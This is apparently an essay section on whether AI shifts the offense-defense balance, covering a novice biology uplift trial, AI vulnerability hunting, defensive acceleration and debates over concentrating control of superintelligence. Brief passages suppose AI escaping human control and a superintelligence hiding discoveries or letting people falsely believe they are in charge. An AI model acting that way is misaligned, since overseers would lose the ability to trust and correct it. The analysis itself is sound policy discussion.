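A longer record seems more comforting. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok has argued that the offense-defense balance, meaning the resources needed to attack successfully compared with those needed to prevent or withstand the attack, rarely changes. Weapons have improved greatly over the centuries, yet the share of people who die in conflict each year shows no clear long-run trend. Tabarrok expects stability because rivals copy new weapons, so an attacker soon has to defend against its own invention and has a strong incentive to find the defense.

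Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, replied in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* that deaths in conflict do not measure the offense-defense balance. The balance describes a particular pair of opponents, usually two states contesting territory, not the whole world. Strong defense can even increase deaths by prolonging wars, as it did in the First World War. Changes in territory might be a better measure, and they suggest that attackers have often won. Four states now control about 30% of the world's land, far more than any four political units could have controlled 100,000 years ago.

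O'Keefe adds that a stable average doesn't protect any particular society, since a brief advantage can be enough to destroy one for good. The worst wars have also become deadlier. Conflicts that killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world were unknown before 1600 and have happened several times a century since. One commenter offered a different explanation, that wars used to be local and now involve much of the world at once. By the commenter's figure, the English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the population, but those deaths barely change the global rate.

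The exchange was about whether humanity could defend itself against a hostile AI. O'Keefe argued that such an AI might use weapons that harm only living things, and so would never need a defense against them. Much the same is true of the apocalyptic residual. A state that invents a weapon has to live in a world where others have it too, but someone who expects to die in the attack does not. Tabarrok's reason for stability therefore applies to most states and many terrorist groups, but not to the people who matter most to the asymmetry argument.

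### Can AI supply the missing skill?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large experiment on whether AI gives beginners the practical skill that Aum lacked. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with safety filters switched off. Scientists judged the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

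The study mainly measured how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% vs. 55%) and producing the virus (18% vs. 12%), but slightly worse at assembling DNA. Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the data, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

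That range includes both a small handicap and more than a doubling. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, acknowledges in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have swung the main result.

The result still surprised many experts, because AI had done so well on written tests. According to one of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virologists at troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, also compared novices with and without AI, but on eight sets of computer-based problems, and the AI users were about four times as accurate. AI helped less in the laboratory trial, where models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences, 40% of the AI group never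 uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Ouagrham-Gormley could reasonably take this as support.

The trial is weaker support than it looks, though. Righetti estimates that if AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning, the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. Reviewers gave somewhat lower figures. The top of the statistical range for the trial's main result is 2.62 times the internet group's success rate, a gain of almost 11 percentage points. So the trial narrowly fails to rule out an effect as large as the one Righetti assumes, and it used a virus that is easier to make than influenza.

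Participants also had only 156 hours each. In a survey that Righetti draws on, forecasters expected about 85% of novices' successes to come from people who keep trying for six months or more. Someone who wants destruction badly enough to be a serious threat is likely to keep trying that long.

The study's most obvious limit is the models it tested. Companies released four new ones during the trial, and those available now are much stronger, so the study is best read as a baseline for later trials. METR recommends repeating such trials about twice a year and starting pilot studies with experts, who are harder to recruit and may gain more. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies did not wait for such evidence and released models with extra safeguards in 2025, because their own tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

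### States and organized groups

All this research is about lone beginners, but the record suggests they may be the wrong people to study. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 actual or possible uses of biological weapons by states between 1915 and 2000. Japan's attacks on Chinese towns caused an average of 330 casualties each, and one started an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people, about 6,000 times as many as the anthrax letters killed. The Sandberg–Nelson model would predict this pattern for attacks that require many difficult steps.

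In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) support their warning about the focus on lone terrorists by pointing to gaps in what AI companies disclose. Some companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic but give no details about chemical weapons or improvised explosives, which involve quite different work. Companies also lack the classified intelligence to judge which groups are dangerous, and governments lack the companies' data on suspicious users. Hersman and Nelson want companies and governments to form formal partnerships to combine this information, but almauroni thinks that will never happen.

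Organized groups don't always do better with unusual weapons. Al Qaeda's branch in Iraq added chlorine to its bombs, but a former CIA officer quoted by the Combating Terrorism Center said that all the deaths came from the blasts. The Islamic State later used similar crude devices dozens of times. Terrorists kill thousands of people a year with ordinary guns and explosives, and according to Breaking Defense, the most likely violent misuse of AI is to improve such conventional attacks. Those attacks could do a great deal of harm without bringing ruin any closer, so they matter more to the additive form of the asymmetry argument than to the fear of extinction.

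Smaller crimes can still give warning of larger ones. Hersman and Nelson suggest that someone who explores a chemical or explosive attack with AI today may be rehearsing for a biological one. Aum followed a similar path. Its leaders covered up an accidental death in 1988, and the next year they murdered a member who wanted to leave, then a lawyer, his wife and their one-year-old son. In 1993 neighbors complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, where members had been releasing what they hoped was anthrax. The police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

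## Can defense keep pace when everyone gains the same tools?

Premise 4 of the asymmetry argument is that nothing offsets the added harm when dangerous abilities spread. The most common reply is that defenders gain the same abilities. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this reply in a 2023 essay for his firm, a16z. He agreed that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do bad things, but he thought only totalitarian control could stop it from spreading, because it is just mathematics and code. Most of the harmful uses are already crimes, and Andreessen wanted to prevent them by using AI for cyberdefense, biological defense and hunting terrorists. If the effort that goes into banning AI went into protection instead, he wrote, there was "no question a world infused with AI will be much safer".

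Andreessen was thinking mainly of professionals "whose job it is to prevent bad things from happening". More recent versions of the reply rely on the number of helpful people. The 235 companies that defended open models in 2026 were counting on large numbers of researchers, and Zuckerberg was counting on everyone with a personal superintelligence.

### When numbers help

Finding a flaw in a program is a best-shot task, because one person who finds it can get it fixed for everyone. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress update on the company's program for using AI to find software flaws, describes a flaw in wolfSSL, a piece of security software in billions of devices. The flaw could have let a criminal pass off a fake website as a bank's. A single repair removes that danger from every device that receives it.

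Suppose a flaw is so obscure that anyone who looks for it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. If 10,000 defenders look, at least one will almost certainly find it. If 100 attackers look, the chance that any of them finds it is only 9.5%. Both results come from the ruin formula, which here favors the defenders because there are more of them.

But each organization has to install the repair itself. If a million organizations use the program and 95% of them update promptly, 50,000 remain exposed, which is plenty for an attacker who will accept any target. Attackers also learn that there was a flaw when its repair is announced. According to TechRadar's *Claude Mythos turns years of security research into 20-hour AI exploits*, the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to about 20 hours in 2026.

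Personal agents could help by installing every update overnight, a chore that people neglect. They would not need to be very intelligent to do it. In this respect Zuckerberg's version of the reply is better than one that relies only on researchers. But agents would help only the people who have one and let it make changes.

### How the balance changes with effort

Giving attackers and defenders the same better tools can change the balance between them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when both sides increase their investment in the same proportion. Tabarrok and O'Keefe disagreed about whether new weapons had shifted the balance over the centuries, but in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, greater investment by both sides can shift it even if the weapons stay the same.

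A wall along half a border gives little protection, because an invader can go around it. If both countries double their spending, the defender can finish the wall, and the invader may be worse off than before. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the Maginot Line as a historical example. France did not extend it along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

Their model of software works in a similar way. A program has *N* flaws. An attacker finds *A* of them, the defenders find *D*, and the defenders fix everything they find. The expected number of flaws that the attacker can still use is

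min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*))/*N*.

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which is at most *N*. The second is the share that the defenders missed. These are the results for ten flaws and equal effort on both sides.

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defenders miss | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
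| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides search harder, the attacker benefits at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once the defenders have found half the flaws, further effort helps them instead, because fewer remain for them to miss. Suppose there are ten flaws and the attacker works twice as hard as the defenders. The attacker has five usable flaws when the defenders have found five, but none when they have found all ten, and a larger budget would not change that.

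Even after the balance turns in the defenders' favor, it can take a long time for anyone to become safe. In a program with 1,000 flaws, the attacker has 250 to use at the worst point. When both sides have found 90% of the flaws, the attacker still has 90, as many as when both had found only 10%. Even at 99%, the attacker has about ten. An attacker who needs only one flaw is hardly hindered until the defenders have found nearly all of them.

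Defense wins in the end only if defenders can cover every point of attack and a covered point is safe. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defense meets the first condition, since interceptors miss and too many of them would interfere with one another. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting, and the defender fires one at every missile, one missile in ten gets through on average. A salvo of ten would then land one hit and a salvo of 100 would land ten, so growth on both sides always favors the attacker.

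### Where the assumptions fail

The software model assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently of each other, which may no longer be true. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, have seen several cases in which someone independently found a bug that AI tools had already identified. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap favors defenders. In the extreme case where both sides found the same flaws in the same order, equal effort would leave the attacker with no flaws to exploit.

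Overlap could also mean that few flaws remain. If two people search separately, find 100 flaws each and have 50 in common, the program probably contains about 200. But that estimate is too low if both used similar AI tools that find the same flaws. Overlap also makes it more dangerous to delay a fix, because the second person to find a flaw might be an attacker. The OpenSSH developers have responded by releasing fixes more often instead of saving them up.

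The model also leaves out new flaws, which most software gains as it changes. Suppose a program gains two flaws every month, and the defenders' monthly search finds half of all its flaws. The count will settle at four before each search and two after, however long the defenders continue. If better tools let them find 90%, about 0.2 flaws will remain on average after each search. AI may lower the count further by catching mistakes before release, but it also lets people write much more code.

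A more serious problem is that the model assumes defenders fix every flaw they find. It treats everyone who wants the program to be safe as one defender, but the person who finds a flaw, the person who repairs it and the people who must install the repair are often strangers.

Pathogens fit the model worst, and Garfinkel and Dafoe left them for future work. A given version of a program has a finite number of flaws, but nobody can list all the viruses that might infect people. Defenders also can't replace the human body with a safer version, as they can with software. A software fix costs almost nothing to copy, while a vaccine has to be tested in trials, manufactured and delivered to each person.

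### What stronger models found in 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company withheld it from the public, saying that nobody yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It gave access to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software. By late May, they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. In June, Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

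Repairs then became the slow part. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the possible flaws its models have found in open-source software. By November 2 the models had flagged 37,966. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers and knew of repairs for 629, about 12%. Many of these maintainers are volunteers, and by May some had asked the company to slow down.

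Critics see this as a failure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 repairs in Anthropic's more detailed ledger, and calculates that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings from September onward but recorded just 15 more repairs. It also reports that the maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. This figure and Anthropic's 94.2% success rate measure different things, because Anthropic's rate includes real bugs that maintainers don't consider worth fixing and some that other people had already reported.

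In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that he found "something fishy about the data", and he objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. The company has a good reason to withhold them until users have installed the fixes, but outsiders can't check much of what it says without them.

The open-source count probably understates how much defenders have gained. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that it excludes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. Microsoft released about 100 repairs a month in 2025. By November 2026 it had released more than 5,100 for the year, including over 1,400 in October, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). Companies using the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to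 repair their own code fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The same kind of tool can therefore produce very different results depending on whether the organization that finds a flaw also has the staff and authority to repair it.

Few of the new discoveries seem to have led to attacks. By November, about 95,000 flaws across all software makers had received catalog numbers, but the US government had added only 217 to its list of flaws attackers were known to use. Of the 1,093 flaws Microsoft repaired that month, only one was already under attack. These figures are encouraging, but they don't show that defense is the reason, since attackers may have had more flaws than they had time to use.

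Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) is less reassuring. Reported flaws were up 114% compared with all of 2025 and exploits were up 70%, but the number of patches in one company's catalog had risen by only 22%. One patch can repair many flaws, so the 22% figure makes defenders look slower than they are. But attackers have clearly gained too. This is roughly what the Garfinkel–Dafoe model predicts for the early stage of growth, though nobody knows how many flaws remain or how far away the turning point is.

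### Organizations that are slow to update

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) are mainly concerned with "trailing-edge" organizations, which run old software, employ few security staff and put off updates. A UK government survey they cite found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

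Neglecting security used to be less reckless than it sounds. Attacks required skilled people, and badly protected companies far outnumbered them. Suppose an attack takes $5,000 worth of labor and has a 10% chance of bringing in $20,000. It loses $3,000 on average, so a criminal seeking profit will leave the company alone. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the same attack makes $1,500 on average, even though the company is no easier to break into. Murphy and Stone expect many organizations to lose the protection that attackers' high costs used to give them.

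These organizations could buy the same tools as everyone else, but many won't buy them in time. They tend to raise spending only after an attack, and much of the harm falls on customers whose data the attackers steal. Murphy and Stone therefore doubt that the long-run result of the Garfinkel–Dafoe model applies to such organizations, because defenders who don't invest never reach full coverage.

Defenders also have good reason to be cautious, because a badly tested update can bring down the system it was meant to protect. Microsoft traced a November 2026 outage, which affected about 80% of its Microsoft 365 customers, to a bug in a July update. An attacker whose tool fails, by contrast, can usually try again. In October, *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) described rapid changes at many companies but very uneven progress across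 the industry, with repairs often taking weeks or months.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which appeared two months before Mythos, did not predict whether attackers or defenders would gain the advantage. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI had so far mostly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger, and that the balance would depend partly on decisions about access, research funding and standards. They noted that defenders in critical industries are at a disadvantage because, unlike attackers, they need assurance that an AI tool is reliable before they can adopt it.

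### Giving defenders a head start

Project Glasswing is weak evidence that people will be safer if everyone has the same tools, because it deliberately gave defenders a tool that others lacked. Its results are better evidence for giving defenders access before others.

How long such a head start lasts depends on how soon others catch up. In May, Anthropic expected many companies to have models as capable as Mythos soon. Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, reached the frontier of performance in July, about three months after the Mythos announcement. A model can match the best on general tests and still be weaker at security work, so the lag in security may be longer. Once an open-weight model catches up on security too, the head start ends, because no company can keep attackers from using it. Mozilla repaired hundreds of flaws within a few months, but some businesses would need that long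 to install a single update.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a broader policy of this kind in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. Defensive acceleration, often shortened to "d/acc", means speeding up technologies that protect people ahead of those that help attackers. His examples ranged from secure software and better ways to check information to air filters and the early detection of disease. He rejected both slowing technology in general and accelerating everything at once.

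Buterin prefers defenses that work without a central authority deciding who is dangerous. An air filter removes a virus whether it came from a terrorist, a careless laboratory or a bat. This is a large advantage over screening people for bad intentions.

Buterin, the best-known advocate of defensive acceleration, acknowledged in a January 2025 follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later*, that these technologies might arrive too late if superintelligence came within a few years. He discussed making companies and users legally liable for harm. If that was not enough, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's large-scale computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, to gain time to prepare.

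### Cleaner air and earlier warning

Biology needs this approach most, because controls on dangerous tools are so weak there. A study cited by Bengio and colleagues found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Another rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and most of those were fully open source. Bengio and colleagues suggest that societies can reduce the danger from any source by limiting the spread of disease indoors, developing antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and improving outbreak surveillance.

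Cleaner indoor air can stop an outbreak even if some buildings don't have it. If each infected person would normally infect three others, preventing more than two-thirds of those infections makes the outbreak shrink. If 80% of infections happen in buildings that could have cleaner air, and the equipment prevents 90% of infections there, each case leads to about 0.84 new ones and the outbreak dies out. If the equipment prevents only 80%, each case leads to about 1.08, and the outbreak keeps growing slowly. The calculation assumes that people mix evenly, and a more contagious disease would need better protection. Filtered buildings still reduce infections when others have no filters, whereas a single unpatched computer can let an attacker into a whole network.

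Early detection helps because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every four days, noticing an outbreak 12 days sooner means facing one-eighth as many cases. That gives doctors a better chance of isolating the people who are ill, but the benefit disappears if officials wait 12 days to act because they are unsure whether to trust the data.

### Safer buildings instead of safer matches

*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) compares this strategy with fire safety. Societies guard against fire by changing the surroundings, using fire-resistant materials, building codes, alarms and fire departments. As of 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. Nobody tries to design a match that won't light for an arsonist. Nielsen likens refusals trained into AI models to attempts to make matches safe, and doubts that they can last.

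He also repeats a half-serious observation, which he attributes to Carl Shulman, that laboratory space built for dangerous airborne pathogens costs only a small multiple of ordinary property in San Francisco, with both very roughly $1,000 per square foot. If biological disasters became frequent enough, protecting most buildings might seem no more extravagant to a rich society than fire safety does today.

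The comparison with fire supports investment in defense, but it is a less convincing argument against controls on dangerous tools. Societies tolerate matches because a fire is usually local and neighboring towns can send help, but they restrict explosives much more tightly. Nobody has made cities bombproof, and Nielsen himself says that homemade nuclear weapons are held back by the scarcity of the material, which governments control fairly well.

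Fire codes improved after disasters exposed their flaws, and aviation became safer as people learned from crashes. Nielsen notes that deaths per passenger fell by a factor of about 50 in 50 years. Companies had a strong incentive to improve safety, because passengers avoid unsafe airlines and crashes are expensive. He expects markets to provide much less safety when the harm is slow to appear or falls on other people. A landlord who installs air filters, for example, pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to people whom the tenants would otherwise have infected. Societies also can't learn by trial and error from an event that destroys them.

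### The limits of a defense-first policy

Defending one field well does little to protect the others. Suppose there are ten unrelated kinds of threat, including cyberattacks, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 1% a year, and perfectly secure software would lower it only to about 0.9%. Cybersecurity provides the best available evidence on what happens when both sides gain strong AI, but its defenders can easily copy a repair and usually survive their mistakes. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, would rather have few people control the strongest AI, partly because every field must be defended at once.

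Nobody can build a specific defense against a threat that nobody has imagined. Nielsen's fear that AI will advance faster than institutions also matters here, because many defenses require whole societies to coordinate. Institutions can sometimes act quickly, as in November 2026, when the US government gave federal agencies three days to deal with a flaw in some versions of OpenSSH. But a patch already existed, and the agencies only had to install it. Refitting a country's ventilation would take many years even if everyone agreed to start tomorrow. General defenses such as clean air and stocks of protective equipment are the best answer to unknown threats, provided that governments pay for them before they know which threats they will face.

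Defensive technology can also make conflict more likely. A country with an excellent missile shield might feel able to attack without fearing retaliation. Its rivals could respond by building more missiles, or by striking before the shield is ready. Similarly, a country that has the only vaccine for a disease could lose its main reason not to use that disease as a weapon. Sharing defenses widely reduces this danger, so defensive acceleration is safer when it favors air filters and open vaccine designs over protection that one side keeps for itself.

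Nielsen argues that fire safety, aviation safety and disease control have all depended on surveillance, but that it gives the watchers power over the people they watch. A system that could spot every attempt to build a weapon could also be used to find anyone trying to organize an opposition party. He hopes for designs that check for specific dangers and reveal nothing else, such as encrypted screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A few such methods exist or are in development, but he says nobody yet knows how to make surveillance in general both effective and safe from abuse.

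## Would keeping power in fewer hands be safer?

If defenders can't keep up in every field, an obvious alternative is to let only a few trusted people hold the most dangerous abilities. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, agrees that advanced AI could help people attack computers or develop biological weapons, and he understands why others therefore want to centralize access. But he thinks this instinct has become one of the least examined assumptions in the AI debate. Whoever holds the power that everyone else gives up may also be cruel or mistaken.

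### One holder or a hundred

Suppose that anyone who gains great power has a 1% chance of destroying everything that power lets them destroy. If people act independently, the risk depends heavily on how they divide the power.

| Who holds the power | Average share of the world lost | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|
| One person who can destroy everything | 1% | 1% |
| 100 people who can each destroy everything | 63% | 63% |
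| 100 people who can each destroy a hundredth | 1% | Almost zero |

If each of the 100 can destroy only a hundredth of the world, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. But the chance of losing more than 5% of the world is about 1 in 2,000, and the survivors can rebuild, as Japan did after 1945.

Ruin might also take several people acting at once. If it takes two of the 100, the risk is 26%. The risk falls to 8% if it takes three, 1.8% if it takes four and 0.3% if it takes five. So spreading the power is safer than trusting one person only if ruin takes at least five of them. If one person could cause ruin alone, the 100 would have to stop about 99% of one another's attempts to be as safe as one ruler.

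The comparison so far assumes that the ruler is no worse than anyone else, which may be too generous. If a ruler has a 10% chance of causing ruin and an ordinary person with the power to do so has a one-in-a-million chance, the ruler is as dangerous as about 105,000 such people. That is a strong reason not to trust the ruler, but it doesn't help the case for giving everyone that power. Eight billion people who had it would be safer than this ruler only if each had less than about a one-in-76-billion chance of causing ruin. Almost any ruler is therefore safer than empowering everyone if one person's share of power is enough for ruin, but the ruler's character matters much more if it isn't.

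### Watching everyone

Bostrom looked for a way to protect a world in which one person's share of power is enough to cause catastrophe. He found that secrecy, control of materials, punishment and other milder measures would not work in every case, which left two remedies. Preventive policing would let states stop almost anyone from carrying out a highly illegal act, and global governance would make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. A world facing an easily made pandemic weapon would need both, because someone could make and use the weapon in any country that refused to monitor its citizens.

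To show how far preventive policing might go, Bostrom imagined that everyone must wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI would interpret the recordings in real time and pass anything suspicious to a human "freedom officer", who could ask the wearer for an explanation or send a drone or the police. Software would blur intimate body parts, and other monitors would watch the officers for abuse. He estimated that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of world output, and the reduction in ordinary crime might pay for it.

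Such a system would accuse many innocent people. Suppose that one person in a million is plotting mass murder, and that the system catches every plotter but wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000. In a population of eight billion, it would flag 8,000 plotters and about eight million innocent people. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would accept jailing 100 innocent people for each real plotter. To reach that ratio, the system could wrongly flag only one innocent person in 10,000.

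Waiting until the danger is clear may not work either, because a surveillance system takes years to build and a blogger could explain a newly discovered weapon to the world in an afternoon. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He acknowledges that this creates the means for "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch the system on. Surveillance could also help despots put down rebellions and help intolerant majorities persecute people with unusual lives or opinions. A world government would be a single point of failure, since supporters of one bad ideology could capture it and then prevent anyone from trying an alternative. A system that worked only with the permission of several independent parties would reduce these dangers, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve that. He claims that the possibility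 of a vulnerable world gives some reason to favor these remedies, and that the reason is stronger the more likely that possibility is. He does not judge whether their benefits outweigh their harms.

Surveillance might also create more of the people it is supposed to stop. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković criticizes Bostrom for saying little about how people come to join the apocalyptic residual. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of them, and names the effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She watches Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and later invites aliens to invade. If stricter policing produces more people like her, governments may respond by making it stricter still, which would produce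 even more of them.

The evidence for this effect is thin. Ćirković relies on a novel and on general scholarship about totalitarianism, and even in the novel, Ye's main ally is an American billionaire radicalized by environmentalism. Aum Shinrikyo, Anders Breivik and the Palm Springs bomber all came from democracies, although police states may have stopped or concealed similar plots. The effect would also have to be large. If surveillance stopped 90% of attempts, it would have to make would-be attackers more than ten times as common to do more harm than good. But this calculation leaves out access to dangerous technology. Ye sends her message from a secret military base, where the regime recruited her for her talent. A state that concentrates dangerous technology has to give some people access to it, and the state's cruelty may have turned some of them against the state.

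Ćirković presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's and accepts that an unlucky world might need something like the freedom tag. He would rather start by resisting totalitarian movements, deradicalizing people, and mapping possible technologies so that researchers can avoid the most dangerous ones.

### Herd's case for a secure ruler

In August 2026, Seth Herd and a pseudonymous writer called cousin_it published a debate on the forum LessWrong titled *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* They had exchanged drafts in private for about ten rounds, each revising to answer the other's points. Both assume that AI will obey whoever controls it, but they disagree about who that should be. Herd, who made his full case in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), thinks one person or a small group would probably be safer in control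 than the majority of humanity.

Herd's argument against spreading power concerns AI that can invent new weapons and quickly build stronger AI. He compares it to a gun that can turn into a nuclear weapon. A balance between rivals can last when each knows roughly what the others can do, but with this kind of AI, anyone might suddenly pull ahead. Whoever strikes first could win outright, which would favor the most vicious. People would need a defense against every kind of attack to be safe without controls, and they would have to develop it in time and without too great a burden.

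Otherwise someone would have to stop people from making such weapons. Herd expects factories and computers to become smaller, more efficient and more widely scattered, so monitoring would have to become more intrusive until it covered almost everything. Whoever ran it would then hold the concentrated power that spreading AI was supposed to prevent. He acknowledges that encryption and publicly verifiable AI systems might let many parties share the monitoring, and hopes someone will work out how.

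Herd's argument for a single ruler is psychological. He thinks "power corrupts" describes history well, but past rulers were never secure, and "secure power probably purifies." Many faced torture and death if they lost power, and fighting to keep it made them worse. They also needed their subjects' labor, and their advisers lied to them. One Soviet official promised Khrushchev that his region would triple its meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that output collapsed in later years. In Herd's view, a ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have no rivals, would not need anyone's labor and could get honest advice. Making everybody rich would cost such a ruler almost nothing, so even slight goodwill would be enough. He believes that most people have more goodwill than ill will, and that decades of safety would make them better still.

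Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under such a ruler at 90% to 99%. He gives a 1% to 10% chance that the person most likely to gain control would be truly horrible, which could cause enormous suffering. He thinks people who are malevolent toward most others make up less than 1% of humanity but are overrepresented in positions of power.

He also limits the claim to future AI that could threaten humanity's existence, and he thinks that distributing current open-weight models broadly probably makes the world safer. He would rather slow or pause the development of stronger AI. He thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one person, and safer still if it answered to the public. He holds his preference partly because of the danger that AI will escape human control, which he thinks grows as more groups race to build it. Without that danger he would be undecided. He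 says the whole matter is too uncertain to risk the future on.

Herd's argument against spreading power is much stronger than his argument for trusting a ruler. If one person's AI can cause ruin, then ruin is more likely with 100 holders than with one, almost regardless of their psychology. He sets aside the record of past rulers because nobody has ever held the kind of power he describes, but this leaves him with very little evidence that such a ruler would improve. He acknowledges that his knowledge of Russian serfdom, his most detailed historical example, comes entirely from asking AI models.

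### Replies to Herd

cousin_it thinks that people treat others badly mainly when they have much more power than them. King Leopold II of Belgium was good to Belgians and horrible to the Congolese, although he was the same man in both places. Herd explains this by the profits from rubber, which a ruler with superintelligence wouldn't need. But being unnecessary may be no protection. The early United States did not need Native Americans' labor, and they fared terribly. Herd replies that settlers wanted their land, and a ruler with superintelligence would have plenty of everything. In that case, cousin_it answers, the ruler could create new favorite creatures and discard the old ones. A ruler with religious or political ideals could also force them on everybody.

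cousin_it also doesn't expect honest advice to help, because rulers will choose an AI that agrees with them. Constant flattery could then draw them further from reality. If there were several rulers, those who spent the least on ordinary people would tend to win, because they would have the most left to compete with. Herd thinks this period of competition would be short, and that even 1% of a hugely larger economy would make people richer than they have ever been. cousin_it doubts that people would get the 1%, because competition can use up any amount of wealth.

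One commenter doubted that comfort makes people better. The commenter argued that people usually change because something in their lives is wrong, and a superintelligence could supply endless distraction instead. The commenter imagined a three-year-old who gets anything they ask for and faces only the challenges they request. That child probably wouldn't grow into a good adult, and a ruler with unlimited power might do no better. The AI could also nudge the ruler toward almost any creed, depending on how its makers had built it. Herd answered that the ruler wouldn't need to improve, since an ordinary person who simply told the AI to make life better would do a great deal of good.

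A critic of Herd's longer essay compared its argument to the claim that real dictatorship has never been tried. The critic argued that nobles who hurt their serfs for modest gains showed they cared very little about them, and that removing the gains would not make the nobles good. Herd replied that his argument only requires rulers to have slightly more empathy than sadism. That may be enough if rulers want only material wealth, but it is less reassuring if they want obedience or worship, which only other people can give. Herd includes among the risks a ruler who controls people's minds to win their adoration, though he thinks few people would want to do this.

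The case for spreading power also has difficulties. cousin_it argues that someone's AI could cure a virus made in a basement, and that police drones could shoot down a murderer's drone, so a lone attacker still couldn't threaten the world. Another commenter called this a bet that defense will beat every weapon that small groups ever get. cousin_it conceded that someone might invent a device in a basement and use it to hold the world to ransom, but thought the danger from all-powerful rulers was much more certain. His virus example is also weaker than it looks, because a cure takes much longer to reach people than a software fix does.

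Herd later noticed that they had mostly been making separate points. cousin_it was warning against putting an elite in charge, and Herd against giving everyone an AI that could take over the world. They agree that people should do neither, and that it would be better either to build no superintelligence or to build one that acts on good values instead of obeying particular people. But a superintelligence with good values would also concentrate power. Interfluidity's *Alignment is confinement*, an essay from May 2025, compares it to a virtuous state that keeps all dangerous abilities for itself. As people's guardian, the superintelligence would keep them safe and perhaps happy, but it might hide discoveries from them or let them falsely believe they were in charge.

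### What governments have done with power

Governments have killed far more people than private individuals have. The political scientist R. J. Rummel coined the word "democide" for murder by governments. In *20th Century Democide*, he estimated that governments murdered 262 million people from 1900 to 1999, six times the number who died in combat in all the century's wars.

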